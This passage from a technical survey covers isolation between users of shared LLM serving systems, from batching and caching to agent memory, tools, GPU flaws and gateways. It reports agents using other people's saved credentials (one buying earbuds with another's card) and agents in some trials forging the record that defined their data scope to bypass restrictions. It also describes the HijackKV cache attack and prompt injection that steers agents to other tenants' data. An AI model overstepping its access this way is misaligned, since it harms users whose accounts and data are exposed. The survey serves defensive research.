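| LLM-42 | 1.16 to 5.15 times Detent's median response time, as the share of checked requests rises from 2% to 100% | Expensive if every request needs protection |
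| CoRun | 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels | Cannot process several prompts together |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token | Settings for the wrong kind of traffic made it up to 4.17 times slower |
| Vosti | 1.36 to 3.19 times the decode throughput of vLLM's deterministic modes, but slower than normal modes | One GPU and no mixture-of-experts models |

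Xin and colleagues, who developed Detent, compared it with LLM-42, which they ran on a newer version of SGLang. Isolation requires protecting every customer, so the relevant figure is the overhead when 100% of requests are protected.

Tests on one model do not establish that another model's outputs are unaffected by batching. Qin and colleagues compared outputs from batches of different sizes and orders. On Llama 3.1 8B, both engines' deterministic modes produced matching outputs in all 296 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, the four configurations they tried produced matching outputs in only 193 to 256. One cause was an attention kernel that changed its method depending on the length of the longest sequence in the batch. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, including comparisons that varied chunking and cache reuse.

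### Why timing remains exposed

Batch invariance fixes which tokens B receives but not when they arrive. A's request may delay B's answer by one step without changing it. Qin and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and the order of service from Vosti's guarantee.

Some of these methods turn an effect on content into an effect on timing. In LLM-42, the rest of the batch can determine whether a token fails the check, and each failure delays the reply. In CoRun, B's prompt waits while the system processes A's alone. The lockstep replica described earlier still needs batch invariance, because without it another tenant's requests could change the answer even if the release schedule were perfect.

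### Are rounding differences contamination or noise?

These differences are arguably noise, because they depend only on how the computer adds B's own numbers. Gond and colleagues point out that the values of other customers' tokens do not enter these sums. If A's text changes but its length does not, the batch size and the order of B's sums stay the same. A policy that lets A's load affect B's waiting time could reasonably permit this effect too.

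Rounding differences also don't necessarily make answers worse. In the mathematics test by Xin and colleagues, Qwen's accuracy in SGLang's normal mode stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three loads, although individual answers changed. The deterministic mode scored 93.6%.

A's presence may still have caused the particular answer that B received, and unchanged average accuracy doesn't help a customer whose correct answer became wrong. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making inference deterministic, but cites tests in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0.

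Rounding can also carry information. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that small numerical differences can identify the system that runs a model, even from the text of its answers. These differences are therefore not just random noise, though they reveal the provider's hardware and software rather than another customer's prompt.

A shared cache weakens the argument from equal lengths. When another request has already put B's prefix in the cache, the engine processes fewer of B's tokens and may add the numbers in a different order. Qin and colleagues compared the model's raw scores with and without cache reuse, and in vLLM's normal mode they matched exactly in only 3 of 14 cases. B's scores can therefore depend on whether someone else sent the same text, even if the provider hides the difference in timing. Qin and colleagues did not try to exploit the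 effect, and it would be hard to detect among other rounding differences.

Rounding differences are therefore permitted influence if the policy allows load effects and separate trust domains do not share a cache. If the domains share a cache, or if A's activity is confidential, rounding differences can be contamination. Shared quantisation scales and full experts differ from rounding because the content of A's request affects them even when the request's length stays the same.

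### Reusing cached text outside its original context

Ordinary prefix reuse is safe for content because the preceding text has to match exactly, but this limits how often an engine can reuse cached computation. Position-independent caching reuses a passage's stored keys and values wherever the same passage appears, even after different text. But those keys and values reflect the text that preceded the passage when the model first processed it. To limit the resulting errors, such systems usually recompute 10% to 20% of the reused entries in the new context.

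*HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one user can exploit this to control another's answer. The attacker submits a specially optimised text followed by a common passage, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. If the cache is shared, a later user who includes the same passage may receive keys and values influenced by the attacker's text. The later user's prompt contains none of that text, so a filter that inspects the prompt cannot detect the attack.

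On questions whose answers were in the supplied passages, the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 94% of cases on average. Misleading text without the optimisation succeeded in at most 23.5%. Text prepared on one model and used against others with at least 8 billion parameters produced the chosen answer in about 37% of cases, though it changed the victim's answer in some way far more often.

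Recomputing more of the reused entries lowers the attack's success rate but takes more compute. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate averaged 39% when the system recomputed half of the entries. In a separate test of two defences, recomputing 80% still left a success rate of 11.5% to 13% and took about 3.5 times as much compute as recomputing 20%.

Reuse out of context can also harm answers without an attack. On one set of questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 73% without reuse to 58% with it, and recovered to 68% when the system used one common method to recompute a tenth of the entries. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a later user could recover private text that preceded a shared passage, so the evidence covers only corrupted answers.

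The attack requires a cache that is both position-independent and shared between users. Zhang and colleagues name LMCache as a commercial platform that supports position-independent caching. Adding a separate salt for each trust domain to the passage's cache key would stop B from receiving a version cached by someone outside B's domain, though a colleague inside it could still supply a corrupted one. For public documents, the provider could instead compute the keys and values itself, with no customer's text before the passage, so that any remaining errors wouldn't come from another customer.

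## Contamination through shared agent memory and tools

An agent can mix its users' information even if the engine keeps every request separate. Many agents save notes, past solutions or whole conversations to build on earlier work, and call tools that read company databases. If one agent serves several people, text from one person's session can end up in another's prompt. The engine then treats that text as part of the second person's request, so cache salts and batch invariance offer no protection.

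### How a saved note changes a later answer

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang and colleagues describe such an agent with three functions. Suppose user u sends a request x, and the agent gives the answer y and takes the actions a. The write function W then updates the shared state S:

S⁺ = W(S, u, x, y, a).

When another user v later sends a request x′, the read function R selects the part of the state that the agent will see, and the answer function f produces the reply and any actions:

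z = R(S⁺, v, x′),

(y′, a′) = f(v, x′, z).

The state may be a bank of past solutions, from which R picks the most similar, or a conversation history that all users share.

Unintentional cross-user contamination occurs when something valid only for user u influences what the agent does for user v and makes v's result worse. User u means no harm, and the saved text contains no hidden instructions. To detect contamination, Yang and colleagues run v's task once with S and once with S⁺, as described earlier.

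In the earlier "last year" example, W saves u's question and the code that answered it, which interprets "last year" as the past 12 months. When v asks the same question but means the calendar year, R finds the saved entry because the wording is almost identical, and f reuses its date rule. The saved solution was correct for u and a sensible match for v's question, but the entry did not record that the date rule applied only to u's request.

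Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of contamination:

- **Semantic:** the agent carries over one user's meaning of a term. In a simulated Slack workspace, a user confirms that the #general channel is only for announcements. A later user asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That is #general, but the agent posts in #random and halves the survey's reach.
- **Transformation:** the agent carries over a rule for processing or presenting results. One user wants hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who asks for a count gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
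- **Procedural:** the agent carries over a way of working. One user wants each medical procedure counted once per patient, and the agent later ranks procedures this way for someone who wants every occurrence counted.

### Contamination rates and write-time cleaning

Yang and colleagues tested two agents, both running on GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to query hospital records and stores earlier questions and their solutions. They tested it on the MIMIC-III and eICU databases. The second, from a framework called MURMUR, works in the Slack workspace and has access to the conversation history of all its users.

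The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent completed correctly without it, and ran every pair three times. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the earlier interaction changed the outcome.

They then had a language model rewrite each interaction before the agent saved it, keeping the general task and removing the user's own preferences, definitions and working habits. If the model could not separate the two, the agent saved nothing. The table gives the contamination rate before and after cleaning, in per cent.

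| Dataset | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| Slack | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

Cleaning worked well in Slack because the shared state was only conversation. In the hospital databases, it removed one user's convention from the text of an entry but left it in the saved code. For example, one user asked for the size of a change in a patient's respiration, ignoring its sign, and the agent saved code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. Cleaning deleted that preference from the question but left the code unchanged, so a later user who wanted the signed change from the first reading to the last got 26 instead of −1.

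The damage from leftover code depended on how closely the agent copied it. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its queries combine several of them, so the agent relied more on saved solutions there than in eICU. Procedural conventions were the hardest to remove because they shape the whole program, whereas a rounding rule may be a single function call.

Many of these errors would be hard for a user to notice. In eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers that looked normal. In MIMIC-III, 41% of failures produced no answer, which at least alerts the user.

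The rates measure what happens once a contaminating entry reaches the agent, not how often contamination happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose conventions that would cause errors, and EHRAgent's memory held only five entries, of which it retrieved the four most similar to each question. Even a random choice of four would have included the contaminating entry 80% of the time. Several of the rates by type are also based on only three conventions.

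These percentages may not apply to current agents. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old, and newer studies test related failures on recent models but do not repeat this experiment.

Deleting a harmful entry may not undo its effects, because the agent may already have derived other notes from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an agent that learned new skills from its own earlier ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

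### What users gain from shared memory

A team could avoid contamination by giving each user a separate memory, but its members would then lose the benefit of each other's experience. Hu and colleagues measured this benefit on three tests with four newer models. The table shows scores averaged over the models.

| Test | Own memory only | With others' procedures | With others' procedures and preferences |
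|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation, correct steps | 43.3% | 46.5% | Not tested |
| Delivery, shopping and travel, tasks completed | 22.4% | 24.2% | 22.8% |
| Coding, score out of 100 | 67.3 | 68.6 | 64.4 |

Sharing procedures helped on every test, though only by 1 to 3 points on average. It helped most when users had little relevant experience of their own. The web test made such a lack of experience more likely by excluding a user's earlier work on the same site.

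Adding other people's preferences cancelled most of the gain on the services test and pushed performance on the coding test below its level before the gain, even though labels marked the preferences as only hints. This is the closest evidence that one user's conventions can still mislead newer models.

Their system, ShareMem, stores shared procedures separately from personal preferences. A shared procedure may tell the agent to check the user's naming convention, but should not contain anyone's convention. The agent looks that up by sending a query q to the current user's preferences P_u. It can choose q but not u, because the surrounding software fixes the user. But a language model decides what goes into the shared procedures, so a personal convention could still end up in one, as it did in the saved code.

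### Disclosure through shared memory

Shared memory can also reveal private information even when every answer is correct. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 265 workplace scenarios. Each fact in a scenario has one label for whether the task requires it and another for which users may know it. For example, HR may know about an employee's medical appointment, but a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy from 10 to 11. A visibility violation occurs when a fact reaches a user who should not have it, including through a memory that the user's agent can read.

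In one set of tests, Gupta and colleagues gave each user an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and compared agents without memory to agents with both a private and a shared memory. The ranges cover three levels of privacy instruction in the prompt.

| Measure | Effect of adding memory |
|---|---|
| Required facts that the agents gathered | 14.2 to 24.9 points more |
| Visibility violations | From 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0% |

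Messages between agents contained fewer inappropriate facts once the agents had memory. With the strictest privacy instruction, the rate fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, because agents looked facts up instead of asking each other. A test of the messages alone would have shown an improvement in privacy, even though more information reached the wrong users' agents through memory.

The models mainly leaked facts that seemed relevant. A single agent with access to everything revealed 35.7% of the private details attached to facts it needed for the task, but only 0.2% of unrelated personal facts. Stricter instructions may therefore help less than removing private details before the agent receives them.

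These rates count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower. Human checkers agreed with the visibility labels in 80.6% of cases, which leaves some doubt about what should count as a violation. The wrong user's agent can also have access to a fact in shared memory without ever reading it.

The simplest cause of such leaks is a search that ignores ownership. Memory systems usually rank entries by how similar they are to the current request, and similarity does not depend on who wrote an entry. According to Lin and colleagues, Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between users to this kind of pooled retrieval in *MemLeak* (2026). In their experiments with synthetic users, each of three measures could block the leak: separate stores, a filter by owner, or a check on the owner of each result before the agent sees it. Lin and colleagues write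 the requirement as

R(q, p, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : p ∈ scope(m)},

where M is the memory, q is the query, p is the principal making it, and scope(m) is the set of principals allowed to read entry m. A summary of several people's entries needs a separate check, because it may reveal something from an entry that p could not read directly.

One missing filter is enough to break isolation between users. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that AgentMemory failed a test of this isolation. According to a later bug report, AgentMemory's shared search function did not filter entries by agent.

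A valid filter can also be too broad. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service that divided a tenant's memory into narrower scopes. With a key for the whole tenant, requests by entry ID returned all 164 entries outside the intended scope, and semantic search leaked such entries in 43.9% of the corresponding probes. The key was valid for the tenant, so this is the same problem as an account that holds more than one trust domain.

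### When agents use another person's credentials

Disclosure becomes more serious when the remembered information lets an agent act. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied agents that remember passwords in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They separate three events: another user's credential reaches the prompt (E), the agent acts in that user's account (B), and the account changes (S). In AppWorld, each event requires the one before it, so

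Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B].

When one store held all the users' 763 logins, searches returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. The rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of storing and searching the logins, and only giving each user a separate store eliminated the exposure.

However, the agents rarely acted on what they found. With notes retrieved in the normal way, DeepSeek Flash used another person's account in at most 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of its 30 runs.

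Next, So and colleagues made misuse more likely by replacing the user's own login for one app with another person's. They varied only how the memory described that login. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the wrong account.

| Model | Record without owner | Owner's name at end of record | Story-like note without owner | Same note naming owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
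| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

For Claude Sonnet 5 with an unlabelled record, exposure was certain. The model used the wrong account in 31 of 35 runs and changed that account in 15 of those 31. The probability of harm was therefore 1 × 31/35 × 15/31 = 15/35, or 43%.

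Naming the owner inside the note nearly eliminated misuse. Across two groups of tasks, misuse fell from 92 runs to 1 in 305 pairs of runs that differed only in the names. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's credentials was much less effective, reducing misuse from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5. When the user's own login was present beside the other person's, misuse fell to 1 and 0 runs, respectively.

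The protection depends on the memory naming the right person. When every note named the current user as owner, DeepSeek Flash used the other person's credential in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend taking the owner's name from the authenticated session and using it in addition to separate stores. Notes that named owners also led models to complete three to five fewer tasks when their memory contained only the user's own credentials.

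Ordinary task scores can miss this kind of harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests.

### Tools that let the model choose a tenant

An agent can reach another tenant's data with its own credential if that credential covers several tenants. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) examine tools that accept a tenant identifier as an argument in *The Stochastic Deputy*. For example, a tool for reading hotel bookings may take a hotel number, check that the caller has access to that hotel, and return its bookings. This works if the caller is an ordinary program whose code determines the number. But a language model chooses the number based on everything in its prompt, which may include text from an outsider.

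Suppose a company manages 20 hotels and its agent is reading emails about hotel 7. One email persuades the agent to look up bookings at hotel 12. The company's credential covers both hotels, so the check passes and the tool returns the data. With this kind of tool, a misled agent can reach

⋃ Rows(t), for every tenant t in E(p),

where E(p) is the set of tenants that principal p may access. In the example, that is all 20 hotels.

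The name comes from an older security problem, the confused deputy, in which a program with special authority is tricked into using it for someone else. Baig and colleagues call a deputy stochastic if it meets three conditions:

- It has authority over more than the current request needs, and selects which part to use.
- Its selection comes from a process that does not guarantee a correct choice.
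- It receives instructions and data through the same channel, so anyone who can add text to its input can compete with its principal's instructions.

One study compared tool designs in 373 trials with eight model configurations and two ways of connecting the agent to the tools. Some trials gave the model a plausible reason to read data outside its scope, and others used injected instructions. In 41 trials with a plausible reason, the models tried to read out-of-scope data 26 times. Each time, the tool checked the tenant identifier correctly and returned the data.

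Their alternative removes the tenant identifier from the tool's arguments, so the agent cannot use the tool to request data from a tenant it is not allowed to access. The agent can still specify dates or a booking status, but the server determines the tenants from a signed credential, and a layer below the tool filters every database query.

Removing the argument was not enough. In 12 of 56 trials, agents bypassed the restriction by forging the record that defined their scope, because they had permission to write to it. If the scope comes from a signed credential, an agent that alters the scope invalidates the signature.

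### A low rate and a read that cannot be expressed

Better models, clearer notes and stricter instructions can all reduce how often an agent asks for the wrong person's data. But trials can only put a limit on that rate. When So and colleagues named the other person in the note, follow-up tests found no misuse in 720 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate could still be

1 − 0.05^(1/720) = 0.4%

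at 95% confidence, which would allow about 4,000 failures in a million similar requests. The rate may also change with a new model or different wording, and an attacker can keep trying until something works.

If a tool has no argument that selects a tenant, the isolation guarantee does not depend on the model's choices. Baig and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the agent completely, and require that even then the tools return only data that the credential covers. Like noninterference, this requirement applies to every possible input, so showing that a system meets it takes an argument from the system's design as well as tests.

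The argument can still fail if the design or the code has a flaw. Baig and colleagues do not have a machine-checked proof, and they assume that the agent has no other route to the database. They also found a bug in their own software that treated group names written with different kinds of numerals as the same tenant.

The effect of a mistake depends on where the filter is applied. If each tool adds its own filter, 30 tools that use 20 tables have up to 600 places where a programmer might forget it. The strongest version gives the application access only to filtered views of the data, so a query that tries to bypass them returns an error. The deployment that Baig and colleagues measured used a weaker version, where all queries are supposed to pass through one software module, but a query that bypassed it could read every tenant's data.

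Filtering by a set of tenants can also be slow. One way of writing the filter made queries take 57 times as long because the database could no longer use its index. A different query let the database use the index again, but only on tables indexed by tenant identifier.

The credential's scope also limits the protection. If the hotel company's credential still covers 20 hotels, a misled agent may mix data from all of them. To confine a session to hotel 7, the company has to issue a credential for that hotel alone.

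The same approach can protect private memories. *AIM* (2026) proposes a shared index in which only the owner of a private entry can retrieve it, and only the creator of any entry, public or private, can change or delete it. ShareMem similarly uses software to fix whose preferences the agent may read.

Access rules do not solve the "last year" problem, because the colleague is allowed to read the shared solution. A team can keep its members' preferences in separate stores, but a person or a program still has to decide which parts of a solution are general before sharing it. If a language model makes that decision, the rate of contamination still depends on the model's behaviour.

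## Influence through shared hardware and shared capacity

Cache salts, access filters and batch-invariant kernels all depend on the chip to keep each program's data separate and to return stored values unchanged. Real GPUs have failed in both respects. Most known attacks require the attacker to run programs on the victim's GPU, which is possible for people who rent time on a shared GPU but not for customers who only send text to a model.

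### Data left behind in GPU memory

When a GPU program ends, its values stay in memory until something overwrites or clears them. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that several makers' GPUs did not clear local memory, a small, fast store beside the processing units, before the next program could read it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 181 MB leaked during one reply from a 7-billion-parameter model. That was enough for an attacker to reconstruct the reply with high precision, provided the victim used an open model that the attacker could also obtain.

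The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their GPUs were not affected. Qualcomm and Imagination released software fixes for some products, and Apple fixed its A17 and M3 chips. AMD took longer and, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*, began to release a new operating mode in May 2024 and was still extending it to more products in 2025. The mode stops programs from running in parallel and clears registers between them. It is off by default, and AMD expects it to slow machines that would otherwise run several programs at once.

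Similar flaws have appeared since. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* describes incomplete clearing of global memory, the GPU's much larger main store. Linux kernels from version 6.10 onward fix this flaw. In May 2026, AMD disclosed that some of its data-centre GPUs did not properly clean up registers shared between virtual machines. According to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026), an attacker would need administrator rights inside one of those machines.

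Leftover data can also affect later computation inside a single serving engine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in the routine vLLM uses to expand compressed weights in the GGUF format. The routine stored the number of entries in a matrix as a 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed about 2.1 billion. For larger matrices the count was wrong, so the routine filled only part of the result. The rest still held data from earlier work, possibly including other customers' data, and the model computed with it.

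MITRE's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) describes a flaw that affected versions 0.5.5 to 0.23.0 and lists 0.23.1rc0 as the version with the fix. The flaw can be triggered without anyone running a program on the GPU, but the operator has to load a model file with an oversized matrix. The entry does not report that anyone used the flaw to recover a customer's text.

### Induced memory errors

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough, the disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. The program can then alter data it has no permission to write.

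*GPUHammer* (2025) presented the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs, using cards with GDDR6 memory, and reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. *GPUBreach* (2026) extended the attack from corrupting data to reading it, and recovered secret keys that another process had briefly held on the same workstation GPU.

The number of errors has also risen sharply. GPUHammer produced 16 bit flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, while *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced more than 114,000 on the same model.

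The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to check what the hardware reads. On these cards, it appears to correct one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two, but three can go undetected. Error correction uses 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. Some cloud providers leave it off by default.

With error correction switched on, Lin and colleagues still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset the GPU. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, an attacker who kept causing errors could keep the machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. Lin and colleagues also took full control of a machine despite error correction, although that demonstration assumed the attacker was its only tenant.

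The evidence so far covers a limited range of hardware. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested or on the GPUs with HBM, the stacked memory in most large AI chips. Server GPUs since NVIDIA's A100 can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it. The risk is clearest on older workstation cards that several tenants share.

#### One flipped bit in a shared prefix

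With prefix caching, one memory error can affect more people, because all requests that share a cache block read the same physical copy. vLLM does not check whether that copy has changed since the engine computed it.

In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured the effect by flipping single bits in the cached values of Qwen3-8B. They did this in software, so the experiment shows what an error would do but not how easily an attacker could cause it. The table gives the results for one kind of flip, which changes a stored number by a quarter to a half of its size. The percentages in the first two columns are shares of the answers that were correct before the flip.

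| Task | Answer changed | Answer became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Short trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Changed programming answers usually still worked, because there are many ways to write a correct program, but changed trivia answers were usually wrong. Using a different batch, with no flipped bit, made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong, so part of the harm on that task is no worse than ordinary rounding differences.

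Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway. In the trivia test, these made up 11% of the questions and accounted for every harmed answer. The harm would therefore look like ordinary mistakes to an operator watching the outputs, and Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached blocks instead. A separate salt for each trust domain also helps, because a flipped bit then affects only the domain that uses that copy.

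### What hardware boundaries separate

In a guide to GPU isolation, Red Hat, which sells software for running shared clusters, compares three ways to divide GPUs between tenants: time-slicing, partitioning the hardware and assigning whole devices. Confidential computing, which encrypts a tenant's data and shields it from the host machine, can supplement these.

| Boundary | What it separates | What tenants still share |
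|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Turns on the processor | Memory capacity and bandwidth, driver, power |
| Hardware partitions | Processing units and memory | Power and, on NVIDIA's version, the driver |
| Confidential computing | A tenant's data from the host's software | Whatever users share inside the protected software |
| Dedicated GPU | The whole device | The host and, unless the operator divides them, the links between GPUs |
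| Dedicated machine | Host and GPUs | The network and the provider's gateway |

Time-slicing gives the best utilisation and the lowest cost per workload, but it does not guarantee full isolation or a fixed amount of capacity. Partitions guarantee each tenant a share of memory and processing power but are less flexible. According to Red Hat, AMD's partitions also separate the driver and have a higher overhead than NVIDIA's.

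#### Leaks between partitions

Partitions do not cover every part of the chip. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a CPU to a GPU. Hardware counters track the GPU's use of data in the CPU's memory and prompt the driver to move frequently used data closer to the GPU. All partitions share one limited pool of counters and one driver, so activity in one partition can prevent or delay moves in another.

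Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could send about 8,500 bits per second through the counters, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. If errors are equally likely for a 0 and a 1, the capacity of this channel is

8,500 × (1 − H(0.015)) ≈ 7,500 bits per second,

where H(p) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability p. At that rate, a program that has access to a 128-bit key could pass it on in about 17 milliseconds. This is Lampson's confinement problem again, with a chip's counters as the covert channel.

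An observer can also learn about a victim who is not cooperating. Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured the driver's delays and used them to identify the running language model with an accuracy of around 90% or more. They also estimated how many tokens it had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

NVIDIA does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and tenants who distrust each other do not share its NVLink connections. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require a shared connection. They did not recover any text, so the leak is coarse if the policy allows neighbours to learn prompt lengths and loads. However, NVIDIA's objection does not apply to the channel between cooperating programs, which could carry any data that a compromised program can read.

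#### Confidential computing and dedicated machines

Confidential computing mainly addresses a different threat, the software and staff that operate the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines NVIDIA's version, which has to protect user data, program code and arguments, and the structures that launch and queue work. NVIDIA's system also erases GPU memory before reuse, which directly addresses leftover data. The host can still see when the GPU logs a memory fault, though these faults are infrequent.

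This does not isolate customers who use the same copy of a model, since they still share a batch, a queue and perhaps a cache. Partitions and whole GPUs have the same limitation, because the serving engine runs on them as a single tenant.

A provider could avoid this by running a separate engine for each customer, but each engine would need its own copy of the weights. For the earlier model with 26 GB of weights, 32 customers would need 832 GB for the weights alone, and the provider would lose the savings from batching.

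Whole GPUs can also sit idle. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) estimated the total cost, including labour, of one developer's coding agent in Taiwan. Running the agent on a share of the company's own GPUs cost 40.1% less than using a commercial service, while reserving the GPUs for it cost 43.8% more. The agent therefore cost 2.4 times as much on dedicated GPUs as on shared ones (1.438 / 0.599). The difference would be smaller with more developers to keep the GPUs busy.

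### When one tenant's errors become another's outage

One customer can slow or block another without reading or altering any data. Most policies permit ordinary delay, although load may reveal something about a customer's activity. Influence is more avoidable when a service responds to one customer's errors by withdrawing capacity from everyone.

Many companies put a gateway between their users and several deployments (running copies of a model, or accounts with a provider). If a deployment returns an error, the gateway may suspend it for a fixed time, called a cooldown, and use the others. Suspending it for everyone makes sense if the deployment is broken, because other users don't waste time on it. It does harm if the error concerned only the customer who received it, or if the deployment recovers before the cooldown ends.

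Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooldown Landmines*, found both problems in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway:

- When A exceeded its own request quota, the gateway rejected the request without contacting any deployment. It could still record a failure against a shared deployment that the request named, and suspend that deployment for B. Two rejected requests were enough to move B to a backup.
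- When A stayed within its own quota but used up a deployment's shared limit, the gateway suspended the deployment for everyone, even after the limit had reset.

In the second case, the unnecessary outage lasts from when the limit clears (τ_clear) until the cooldown expires (τ_expire). If a limit resets after 2 seconds and the cooldown lasts 15, other customers lose 13 seconds of usable service. In a test with a 15-second cooldown, direct requests to the deployments succeeded 3, 6 and 9 seconds after A stopped, but the gateway still refused B.

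Brief bursts can therefore cause long outages. In two 90-second runs, a sender that was active for at most about 4% of the time caused the gateway to deny roughly two thirds of another tenant's requests. These runs used simulated deployments and did not enforce individual quotas, so the figure may not apply to a real service. The sender need not be malicious, since a badly written program that retries too quickly could have the same effect.

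An outage can also change what B receives. If B requires its data to stay in one region and the gateway has suspended every deployment there, the gateway may send B's requests to a backup outside the region. The gateway broke the regional rule in all 20 trials with such a backup, and it refused every request when backups were disabled. In another test, five agents voted on the answers to questions. One of them, the attacker, always voted the same way, and by blocking the other four it changed all eight decisions that had gone against it. Requiring at least three votes prevented this, but the group then reached no decision.

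#### Keeping the cooldown with the tenant that caused it

Gao and colleagues propose that the gateway mark rejections caused by a customer's own quota, so that these rejections cannot affect any deployment's record. They also propose that the gateway keep a separate cooldown for each tenant when a deployment reports too many requests, while other errors still suspend the deployment for everyone.

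Let G(d) be 1 if a general cooldown is active for deployment d, and Q(d, t) be 1 if tenant t has its own cooldown there. The gateway excludes d for tenant t if

G(d) = 1 or Q(d, t) = 1.

If A sends too many requests, the gateway changes only Q(d, A). Whether B is excluded depends on G(d) and Q(d, B), so A's cooldown doesn't affect B's exclusion. The gateway therefore has noninterference for one part of its state, but A can still use up capacity that B needs.

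In five paired runs after the deployments had recovered, the original gateway sent 54 of B's 60 requests to a backup, and the modified gateway sent none. A shorter cooldown also restored B's service, but it let A resume just as quickly and doubled the number of attempts during an overload.

The drawback of separate cooldowns is that each tenant has to discover the overload for itself. With 64 tenants and a deployment that kept refusing requests, the median number of attempts rose from 15 to 209. If all tenants depend on one provider quota, most of these attempts are wasted. The median response time also rose, from 19 to 25 milliseconds, with 16 tenants and healthy deployments.

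Immediately after recovery from a real fault with four tenants, the original gateway served 35 of 40 requests and the modified one served only 13. Both gateways handle such faults with a shared cooldown, and the difference remains unexplained.

Gao and colleagues found exclusions similar to LiteLLM's in Kong, another gateway, when it was set to assess deployments by the errors that users received. This setting is off by default, and regular test requests to the deployments restored service after about 9 seconds.

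### A bound on unequal service

Even with the gateway fixed, customers still compete for a busy engine's time. Engines usually serve requests in order of arrival, so a customer who sends ten times as many requests as another gets roughly ten times the service. Quotas limit this imbalance but leave capacity unused when other customers are idle.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheduler with a provable fairness bound. The scheduler, called Virtual Token Counter, keeps a running total of the work done for each client. Each input token adds a weight w_p to the total, and each output token adds a larger weight w_q because it takes longer to process (for example, w_p = 1 and w_q = 2). When there is room for another request, the scheduler takes one from the waiting client with the lowest total.

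Let W_f and W_g be the weighted service that clients f and g receive during some period. If both have requests waiting throughout, then

|W_f − W_g| ≤ 2U, where U = max(w_p L, w_q M).

L is the length of the longest prompt, and M is the largest number of tokens that the running batch can hold. The argument has three steps:

1. The scheduler admits new work only for the client with the lowest total. That client may overtake the other while its admitted requests finish, but memory limits how much work those contain. The two totals therefore never differ by more than U.
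2. The service a client receives during the period is the increase in its total.
3. At worst, f starts the period U behind g and ends it U ahead, so f receives 2U more service.

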